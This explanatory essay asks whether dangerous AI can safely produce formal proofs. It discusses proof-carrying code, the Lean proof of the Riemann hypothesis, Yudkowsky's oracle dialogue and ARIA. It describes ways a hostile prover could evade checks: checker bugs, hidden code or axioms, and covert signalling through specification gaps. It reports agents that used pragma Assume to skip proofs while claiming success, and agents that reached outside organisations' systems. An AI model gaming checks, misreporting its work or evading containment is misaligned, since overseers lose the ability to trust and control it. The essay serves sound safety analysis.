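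A power company can't postpone the threat that other people's AI poses to its software. If a trusted prover becomes available a year after attackers get capable models, the software stays exposed for that year. ARIA now expects this to happen, which is why it funds teams to use frontier models immediately. Later proofs would still be useful, since a verified firewall would stop attacks in the years that follow. But anyone who can verify the most exposed systems sooner, even with a model they don't trust, has a strong reason to do so.

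Waiting for trusted models to improve also works better when the verification task stays about equally difficult. A small operating system or a cryptographic library doesn't become much harder to verify from year to year, so a trusted model can eventually become capable enough to verify it. If a scheme has to provide guarantees about the newest frontier AI, the task may get harder as fast as the trusted model improves.

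### Are the later small models safe?

The cheap provers of late 2026 might already be dangerous by the standards of 2024, but we can't tell from their proof scores. Nemotron shows how closely the ability to prove and the ability to do harm can be linked. Moshkov and colleagues trained one of its models on more than 400,000 examples from DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the two open models that AISI found to be only months behind the frontier in cyberattack. The examples were mathematical, though, so Nemotron didn't necessarily learn any hacking from them.

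The danger from a fixed level of hacking skill can also fall over time. If defenders use frontier models to find and fix the flaws that a given model could exploit, that model becomes less of a threat, and a small prover of the same ability may become safe enough to trust. This protection is much weaker against biological threats, because people can't fix their bodies' vulnerability to a new virus the way they fix flaws in a browser.

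Developers can also try to make $\ell_D$ longer by keeping hazardous material out of a small model's training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that such filtering was effective and selective in open protein models, but that further training might undo its effects. Developers have not yet shown that filtering works as well on hacking skill in a software prover.

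## What does a checked proof still secure if its author is dangerous?

Builders who can't wait for a trusted prover may have to take their proofs from a dangerous model. Necula and Lee (1996) addressed a similar problem in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. An operating system loads a stranger's program into its core, where a hostile program could do almost anything. They required the stranger to attach a proof that the program is safe. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes the method for host systems in general.

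### Proof-carrying code

The receiver, or host, first publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may write only to its own block of memory. The sender supplies a program and a proof. The host uses the program's instructions to work out the statement that must be true if the program obeys the policy. A checker then tests whether the proof establishes that statement, and the host runs the program only if it does.

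Suppose a program owns 16 memory cells, starting at address $b$. It receives a number $i$, checks that $i < 16$, and writes to cell $b + i$. The host derives the statement

$$\forall i \ge 0:\; i < 16 \Rightarrow b \le b+i \le b+15,$$

which is easy to prove. If someone deletes the check from the program, the host derives a statement without the condition $i < 16$. That statement is false, so neither the old proof nor any other can establish it.

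The sender can't substitute an easier theorem, because the host itself derives the statement to be proved. The host also doesn't need a digital signature or an outside authority to vouch for the sender. A signature would only identify the sender, which helps little if the sender is dangerous.

### What follows from acceptance

Let $S$ be the statement, $w$ the proof, $A$ the axioms and $K$ the checker. Then

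$$K(S, w) = \text{accept} \;\Rightarrow\; A \vdash S \;\Rightarrow\; S \text{ is true},$$

where $A \vdash S$ means that $S$ follows from the axioms. The first step requires a correct checker, and the second requires a sound logic and true axioms. For $S$ to be the fact people wanted, its definitions must also mean what they think. The author doesn't come into it, so a theorem with a hostile author is as true as any other.

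A checker deserves less confidence when the proof's author is capable and hostile. Suppose one wrong proof in a trillion would trigger a bug that makes the checker accept it. A careless author who submits a thousand wrong proofs has about one chance in a billion of getting a false theorem accepted. A capable hostile author could study the checker's source code, find the bug, and write a proof that exploits it.

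Lean's users knew about this problem before 2026. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Violeta Hernández recalled that someone had proposed a blockchain system for verified Lean proofs, and that other users immediately found many ways to cheat it. She had great confidence in Mathlib, but was disappointed that Lean could not offer the same guarantee in "adversarial situations".

The files of a Lean proof can contain malicious code because Lean is a general-purpose programming language. *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), a set of instructions for checking a proof about error-correcting codes, warns that such code could spoil the verification or destroy other files. If the author might be hostile, people need to separate the proof from any accompanying code before trusting the result.

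### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude. The volunteers who checked it took precautions that would also have made sense against a hostile author, although nobody has suggested that Claude was trying to deceive anyone.

The hypothesis is about the zeta function $\zeta(s)$, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. In Mathlib, it amounts to

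$$\zeta(s) = 0,\; s \ne 1,\; s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Re}(s) = \tfrac12.$$

Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported this formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude chose it.

The volunteers still had to check that nothing in the code redefined $\zeta$, as a prover might redefine the tank's capacity. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the volunteers put the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

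Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. The checkers ran on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not reach them, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) notes that on 22 November Lean's own kernel had accepted every module but had not finished a run over the full export.

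On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions of the proof, one of about 300,000 lines and one of about 76,000. Both have passed independent checks, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reported that nobody had documented a serious error by the beginning of December. There is very little doubt left that the theorem is true.

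Human understanding of the proof is much further behind. The mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo is writing a 265-page guide, but it still relies on the code for a central part of the argument (Infobae, *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann*, 2026).

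The compact version is less than 0.5% as long as the original, so most of the original was unnecessary for proving the theorem. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes Alpöge describing the Lean as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". A hostile author could have filled millions of those lines with anything that compiles, and the kernel would still have accepted the theorem. That extra material could affect people who study the text, or AI models that train on it.

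A hostile author could also exploit axioms, which a proof checker accepts without proof. On 29 November Axiom Math announced an extension of the result to a wider class of functions. The extension assumes three outside results as axioms. Root.cz reports that an independent check found exactly those three, but that someone still has to confirm they match the published theorems.

### Yudkowsky's provability oracle

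Long before this proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, used the Riemann hypothesis as an example in a dialogue about how far people could safely use a hostile AI. In the dialogue, Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that it might still have the wrong goals, and that every restriction makes it less useful.

Alice keeps adding restrictions: she would put the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, run it inside layers of simulation, and let it send only a few bits at fixed times. Bob asks what anyone could do with so few bits. Alice suggests asking the AI which of two policies would be better for getting the world out of danger, but people couldn't tell whether the answer was honest, and a single bit could lead them to choose the worse policy.

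In Alice's final version, people choose the theorems in advance. The AI submits proofs in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. A verifier outputs 1 if a proof is valid and 0 if not, and thermite then destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work, but says the design is now useless.

The policy question and the theorem both have one-bit answers, but the AI can answer the policy question however it likes. With the theorem, if the verifier is sound, the AI can get a 1 only by supplying a valid proof. It can still produce a 0 by withholding a proof it has found. If people submit 1,000 provable theorems, the AI can control up to 1,000 bits by choosing which ones to prove. People should treat a 0 as no answer, because the AI could manipulate anyone who took it as evidence that the theorem was false.

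Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. Most of the work in his field, the theory of safe AI, is thinking up the right theorems. He estimates that the box would have advanced the field by a week or a month.

Alice then proposes letting the AI suggest theorems too, such as one outlining an AI design that could safely build its own successors. Bob worries that the AI would slip in a trick that lets it take over. The theorem could be true and its proof valid, but people might build the design without noticing a danger the theorem didn't cover.

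This channel can carry much more information than a yes or no. A 1,000-character text in an alphabet of 100 symbols can carry $1{,}000 \times \log_2 100$, or about 6,600 bits, and people would read it for ideas. A kernel can reject false theorems, but it can't identify true theorems that would lead their readers to make a bad decision.

Bob's complaint that the box is useless is convincing for theoretical research but less so for software. Engineers often know which theorem they want proved, such as that a particular program never writes outside its memory, and a "yes" would let them run that program. But if they destroyed the proof, they couldn't repair it the way the xv6 project did when the code changed.

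### What the specification leaves open

A hostile author can also do harm through a program that meets its specification. A controller that never pumps keeps the water tank within its limit, and so does one that works normally but stops pumping when the fire brigade needs the water. Both proofs would be correct. To exclude these controllers, people have to add to the specification that the tank must supply water, and under which conditions.

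Even a better specification usually allows several programs, and the author chooses which one to supply. Suppose the specification lets the controller either pump or wait whenever the level is between 50 and 90 litres. If the level stays in that range, the controller makes one free choice a minute, or 1,440 a day. A hostile author could write a controller that never lets the tank overflow but uses the pump as a signal, with "on" for 1 and "off" for 0. If the controller has access to the plant's 256-bit encryption key, anyone who can hear the pump could learn the key in a little over four hours.

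Accidental errors get through such gaps too. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Tobias Philipp describes security software that agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in Ada/SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. The agents also wrote most of the specifications, which Philipp reviewed. The verification tool generated 49,280 proof obligations, which are statements that must hold for the code to meet its specification. Automatic solvers or proof assistants proved all of them.

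One program used SSH, a protocol for secure connections between computers. Both sides have to derive the same encryption keys from a shared secret $K$, a hash $H$ of their first messages, a letter $X$ that distinguishes the keys, and a session identifier. The agent swapped two of these:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{standard:}\quad & \mathrm{HASH}(K \,\|\, H \,\|\, X \,\|\, \mathit{session\_id})\\ \text{agent:}\quad & \mathrm{HASH}(K \,\|\, X \,\|\, H \,\|\, \mathit{session\_id})\end{aligned}$$

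where $\|$ joins pieces of data end to end. Every obligation for this program passed, because they only ruled out run-time errors such as reading outside an array. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, also appeared to work, because it doesn't depend on these keys. Then the first encrypted packet failed.

Testing against OpenSSH exposed this mistake because the two programs ended up with different keys. The same test might not expose sabotage, because a hostile author would want the program to work with OpenSSH. Such an author could, for example, make the program's secret numbers predictable, and the connection would still work. The proofs in Philipp's project did not cover the part of the system that supplied the random numbers.

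Even a complete description of a program's outputs leaves out its timing. Two programs can return the same answers while one takes slightly longer for some secret keys, which lets an attacker work out the key by measuring the delay. Philipp ran automatic tests for such leaks on some of the code but did not prove there were none.

In the same study, an agent also weakened the check itself. While working on a post-quantum encryption scheme, the agent couldn't prove some obligations, so it used `pragma Assume`, which makes the tool accept a fact without proof, and reported success. Philipp noticed and banned this use of the command. The agent later used another command to exclude many parts of the code from proof. An automatic ban on that command wasn't practical because some code, such as networking code, legitimately needs it, so Philipp relied on written rules and human review.

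These agents were probably only trying to finish the task, yet they found two ways around the check. A hostile agent would also try to make its changes look legitimate. Builders who use such an agent therefore need a program outside its control that lists every assumption and every unproved part, as Sutherland's axiom check did for the Riemann hypothesis.

Checking a proof does not limit what an AI does while it searches for one. A prover working on a large system may run for days with access to files, commands and other agents. In 2026, several AI agents reached the systems of outside organisations while companies were evaluating them. An AI could attack another organisation and still produce a valid proof, because the kernel checks only the proof. Builders have to contain the AI during the search by other means.

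### Four arrangements and what each must trust

How much a dangerous author can do depends on how much of the work people give it. Each row of the table adds to the work given to the AI in the rows above.

| Arrangement | What the AI also decides | What people must also trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed theorem, with only a yes or no | Whether to supply a proof | The statement, its definitions and axioms, the logic and the checker |
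| AI-written proof that people keep | The lemmas and the text of the proof | Their safeguards against harmful code or ideas in the text |
| AI-written program with a proof | Everything about the program that the specification leaves open | That the specification covers all the behaviour that matters |
| AI-written specification | What the theorem is about | Their own review of the specification, and any independent tests |

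All four need containment while the AI runs. If the theorem is about software, people also have to trust the link between the formal program and the real one, including any compiler and hardware that the proof doesn't cover. A theorem about a physical system also depends on whether its world model is right.

The Riemann hypothesis proof belongs in the second row, because people fixed the statement but kept the text. Verification of existing software can work this way too. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translated production cryptographic code from Rust into Lean and used separate libraries for its specifications. Two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, then wrote the proofs. Klaus and colleagues write that "AI output cannot compromise soundness", because the kernel checks every proof. That holds for the proofs if the kernel is sound,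 but the result also depends on the tools that translated the Rust code.

In the third arrangement, proof-carrying code, the host can reject any program that breaks its policy, but the sender still chooses among the programs that obey it. If the policy covers only memory, a program may obey it and still return wrong answers. A more detailed specification leaves the author less choice, but people have to do more work to write it.

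Most of Philipp's software belongs in the fourth row. One exception is a hash map, a data structure for which a person wrote both the code and the specification. For the rest, the agent could misread a standard, write the misreading into the specification and prove that its program meets that specification. Philipp also warns that an agent that writes both the code and its tests can put the same wrong assumption in each. Using a different AI to write the tests would help only if the two AIs neither made the same mistakes nor cooperated.

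The fourth arrangement is safest when the specification is short. A mathematician can read Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis in a minute, though checking the definitions behind it takes longer. The much longer definitions behind the xv6 theorem would give a hostile author far more places to hide an error. Its two expert authors nearly missed the gap in their crash-safety theorem, even though nobody had tried to hide it.

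## If only dangerous AI can do the work, does the case for provable safety fail?

A kernel can check a dangerous AI's proofs, but builders who run that AI to get them take a risk that provable safety was supposed to remove. Critics have argued that this makes the approach circular. Their argument has four premises:

1. A useful safety guarantee for a powerful AI requires hard proofs and a good world model.
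2. Only frontier AI can produce them.
3. An AI that capable is already dangerous.
4. A guarantee that arrives after dangerous AI does is too late.

If all four are true, provable safety can't make powerful AI safe in time.

### Where the objection comes from

The objection dates from *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early plan that Dalrymple posted in December 2022 under the name davidad. He has since called the draft largely outdated, but it has the same parts as Guaranteed Safe AI. AI services would help people write a world model and describe the outcomes they want to rule out. Other software would train a policy (a rule for choosing actions) inside that model, and a checker would prove limits on how badly the policy could behave. People would then decide whether to deploy the policy for a fixed period.

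Dalrymple wanted this policy to be powerful enough to end the period in which AI might cause a catastrophe. Because no single model of the world would be exactly right, he proposed a whole set of models, $\mathcal M$, with the proof covering the worst of them. For a policy $\pi$ and an accepted risk $\epsilon$, the theorem would look something like

$$\min_{M \in \mathcal M} P_M(\text{no catastrophe} \mid \pi) \ge 1-\epsilon.$$

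A harmful policy would fail if even one model in the set gave the harm a probability above $\epsilon$.

Kolly and Segerie explained the plan at greater length in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, published in April 2023 and proofread by Dalrymple. They warned that "we need to be very close to AGI to complete this plan". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) They thought building the world model would take an AI more capable than one that could publish at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In their view, an AI at the NeurIPS level could already start improving itself, so only strong global coordination could prevent runaway self-improvement before the world model was finished.

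Supporters have raised the problem too. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want powerful AI to run as ordinary verified programs instead of neural networks. One way to get them is for an AI to turn its own knowledge into code, but they concede that this may require at least AGI, by which time, "according to some researchers, it will already be too late".

### Does every useful guarantee need a hard proof and a rich world model?

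Dalrymple's original plan, as Kolly and Segerie describe it, called for a world model that draws on some 2 million scientific papers and covers everything from quantum chemistry upwards. Dalrymple thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. One reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post found this very implausible. The reviewer also doubted that the approach could produce a provably safe robot factory, which they considered roughly the minimum such an AI would have to achieve to be useful.

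Other guarantees require much less. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a computer that nobody can log in to without valid credentials. They also describe AI chips that stop working unless they keep receiving digital tokens, so a regulator could shut down an AI by withholding the tokens. The world model for such a chip has to cover its circuits and the ways someone might tamper with it, but not everything the AI might do in the world. Tampering is still hard to model, and the proof wouldn't make the AI safe, but it would give people a more reliable way to shut the AI down.

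Tegmark and Omohundro think that only proofs can guarantee control of AGI. If so, the circularity objection is far more serious. They argue that a computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. This is right in principle, because one could prove a true property by checking every state. But a device with only 1,000 bytes of memory has $2^{8000}$, or about $10^{2408}$, possible states, so such a proof may be far too long to write. People may therefore fail to find a proof for a system that has no flaw. They would be less certain of its safety, but they could still test it, monitor it and limit what it can reach.

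### Does the work need a frontier model?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that AI below level 4 of Anthropic's risk scale could do much of the proof work at a near-expert level. A level-3 system would index the literature of mathematics and computer science. Similar models would translate the theorems in it into a formal language, and a prover would try to prove them. If the prover succeeded and the formal theorem was as useful in later proofs as the original, both the translator and the prover would train on the result. The prover would interact only with a proof checker and a growing library of facts.

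The results of 2026 support the claim about proofs, since cheap models such as Haiku 5.5 could prove theorems about short programs. But nobody has shown that these models are safe enough to trust, and the proposed prover might not be either. Dalrymple and his co-authors expect it to know little about the outside world, yet the computer science literature includes a lot about how to attack computers.

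This reply is weaker for world models. Kolly and Segerie hoped that "almost general AIs but not yet too dangerous" could help to write them, but no experiment has tested this on a real physical system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that engineers have written models by hand for aircraft controllers, so builders may not need AI in some cases. People are much less likely to manage without a very capable AI when modelling social or biological systems.

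### Can people use an AI that is capable of harm?

An AI with dangerous capabilities may not tend to use them, and part of the danger comes from its users. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines a level-3 system as one that substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows some low-level autonomy. A model that could help a terrorist is dangerous to release, but a verification team can run it on its own servers without giving terrorists access. For that team, the more relevant dangers are theft of the model and harmful actions by the model itself.

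An AI can cause harm without being hostile, for example by breaking into someone else's system to complete its assigned task. Builders would therefore still need to contain it, but only while it produces the proofs. Suppose a contained AI has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster each day, and the proofs take 100 days. The total risk is about 0.1%. If the same AI ran without containment or guarantees at a risk of 1 in 10,000 a day, the total over ten years would be about 31%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show why using a dangerous AI to produce a guarantee isn't necessarily circular, since people can accept a small risk to avoid a larger one.

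This reasoning assumes that the guarantee is sound once the proofs are finished. A commenter on Dalrymple's draft pointed out that an AI able to find a suitable policy is "putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". If one in a million of the policies that satisfy the theorem would cause a disaster, a careless AI is unlikely to choose one, but a hostile AI could search for one.

Even an AI with no hostile aims can apply this pressure. Suppose the world model of the open water tank leaves out rain, and the tank's owners ask for a controller that keeps it as full as possible. The best policy in that model is to hold the level at exactly 100 litres, where any rain makes the tank overflow. A less effective controller that usually kept the level near 90 litres would satisfy the same theorem and be safer in practice.

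Dalrymple's draft answers part of this worry. AI would speed up the search for a proof, but it could affect only the resources the checker needs, not its correctness. He also expected that people would discover any false main assumption in the plan before deployment, so the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is reasonable for proofs, since people can see when they don't have one, but it is too optimistic for world models, because a model that omits rain can pass every check people think of before deployment and then fail when it rains.

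### Is a late guarantee useless?

Tegmark and Omohundro's main reply is that people can check a proof whatever the goals of the AI that wrote it. They would let a powerful AI write the program and its proof, but not the proof checker, and people would control the specification. For example, an AI might learn to balance a power grid and then write its method as a verified program. The operators could run the program and turn the AI off.

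This plan depends on turning what a network has learned into ordinary code. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are especially good at learning, but that other software can run a method just as efficiently once it is known. If an AI can't explain its method, a second AI with full access to its network could try to extract the method. In 2023, they considered progress in this field, mechanistic interpretability, remarkably fast. But extracting all of a frontier model's skills as readable code would be very different from verifying xv6, which people had already written as a program.

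Even if the method works, one company's guarantee doesn't stop its competitors from deploying unverified AI. Kolly and Segerie thought the major laboratories would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year while carrying out Dalrymple's plan. His roadmap called for the laboratories to commit themselves by 2028 and for an international consortium by 2029. A pause would give the verifiers more time, so whether a guarantee comes too late depends partly on politics.

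Guarantees that protect infrastructure don't require everyone to take part. Tegmark and Omohundro would first secure nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous germs, then AI chips, the factories that make them and their supply chains. Replying to Dickson and other critics, Ammann similarly argued that secure software and infrastructure would limit the damage from hostile AI. Such protection is useful even if it arrives after the first dangerous models, although it can't undo earlier attacks.

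Tegmark and Omohundro apply their scheme to a scenario from the Center for AI Safety in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. Under the scheme, the design software, the computer chips, the DNA machine and the drones would each refuse to act without a suitable proof. Some of these proofs are much harder than others. Showing that a chip runs only approved programs requires a model of the chip, while showing that a new biological design is harmless requires biological knowledge that nobody has. But the terrorists need every stage to work, so defenders can start with the stage that is easiest to secure. The terrorists could still succeed if they found an older machine without the checks.

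### How ARIA changed its aims

ARIA's change of course shows how a programme can respond to the objection. In its original 2024 plan, ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations in safety-critical industries would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a gatekeeper, a system that verifies that each action is safe before allowing it.

That agreement is now less likely to come in time, so Ammann's revised plan is instead to improve "societal resilience" faster, mainly by making software, hardware and critical infrastructure much harder to damage.

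ARIA's new aim largely avoids the objection about timing. A gatekeeper has to be in place before the AI it controls can do harm, but a verified firewall can still help if someone installs it later. And if attackers already have dangerous AI, defenders who use it too add less to the total danger. But ARIA has given up a good deal, because a firewall can't stop an AI from manipulating people and doesn't make the AI on either side of it safe.

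The programme also still depends on how the AI behaves. Ammann writes that the amount of help people can get from AI "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". An AI is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intend. Its behaviour matters even though a kernel checks every proof, because the need for trust shifts to the specifications and the assumptions around them as proofs become easier to produce.

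ARIA wants a small human team to be able to direct and audit a much larger fleet of agents. People can concentrate on the assumptions that matter if the agents are honest about which ones those are, but they have to read every assumption if an agent might hide a false one anywhere. For a hundred systems like xv6, all on the same processor, that would mean reading about 481,000 lines of definitions and processor description. Tools that search for counterexamples and hidden assumptions would reduce the work, but people would first need good reason to trust those tools.

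Provable safety therefore can't fully replace alignment. A few people could supervise a huge amount of verification by well-aligned agents, but if the agents were hostile, people could safely use only as much of their work as they could audit.

### What remains in each case

A scheme's value depends on whether trusted models can write its proofs and whether they can write its world model. The table separates these questions for one proposed guarantee. It assumes that human experts help in every case and that people can write an adequate specification.

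| | Trusted models can write the world model | Only dangerous models can write the world model |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted models can write the proofs** | The scheme works without dangerous AI, so the circularity objection fails. | The proofs are safe to obtain, but the guarantee is only as good as people's audit of a dangerous model's account of the world. |
| **Only dangerous models can write the proofs** | Builders contain a dangerous model while it proves statements that people have fixed. The kernel checks the results. | A dangerous model writes both parts. The kernel can check the proofs, but nothing comparable can check the world model. |

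Needing a dangerous AI to write the proofs is a smaller problem for provable safety than needing one to build the world model. If only the proofs require it, builders have to contain the AI for a while, but they end up with theorems they can trust. If the world model requires it, they can't trust the guarantee itself, because the AI could leave out exactly the hazard it intends to exploit.

The same technology can belong in different cells for different tasks. Software on a well-documented processor probably belongs in the left-hand column, since engineers can describe the processor themselves. A robot factory is harder to place, because it involves machines, materials and people. Even a dangerous AI may be unable to write a world model good enough to prove anything useful about an AI that gives advice on any subject.

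The objection is strongest in the bottom right-hand cell. If a gatekeeper for general AI belongs there, builders would be relying on a dangerous AI to describe the risks of AI. They could still choose a narrower task, such as verifying a firewall, for which people can write the world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends a portfolio of safety methods partly because verified sensors or remote off switches may be feasible even if its most ambitious proposals are not.

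Other plans for making AI safe face a similar circularity. Kolly and Segerie compare Dalrymple's plan with OpenAI's plan at the time, which was to have AI research how to align more capable AI. They thought both plans needed AI close to AGI, but OpenAI's needed somewhat less capability and might be more realistic. However, a kernel can check a proof from an untrusted AI, while people have no equally reliable way to check its advice on alignment. If builders have to use dangerous AI for safety work, proving fixed statements is one of the safer jobs they can give it.
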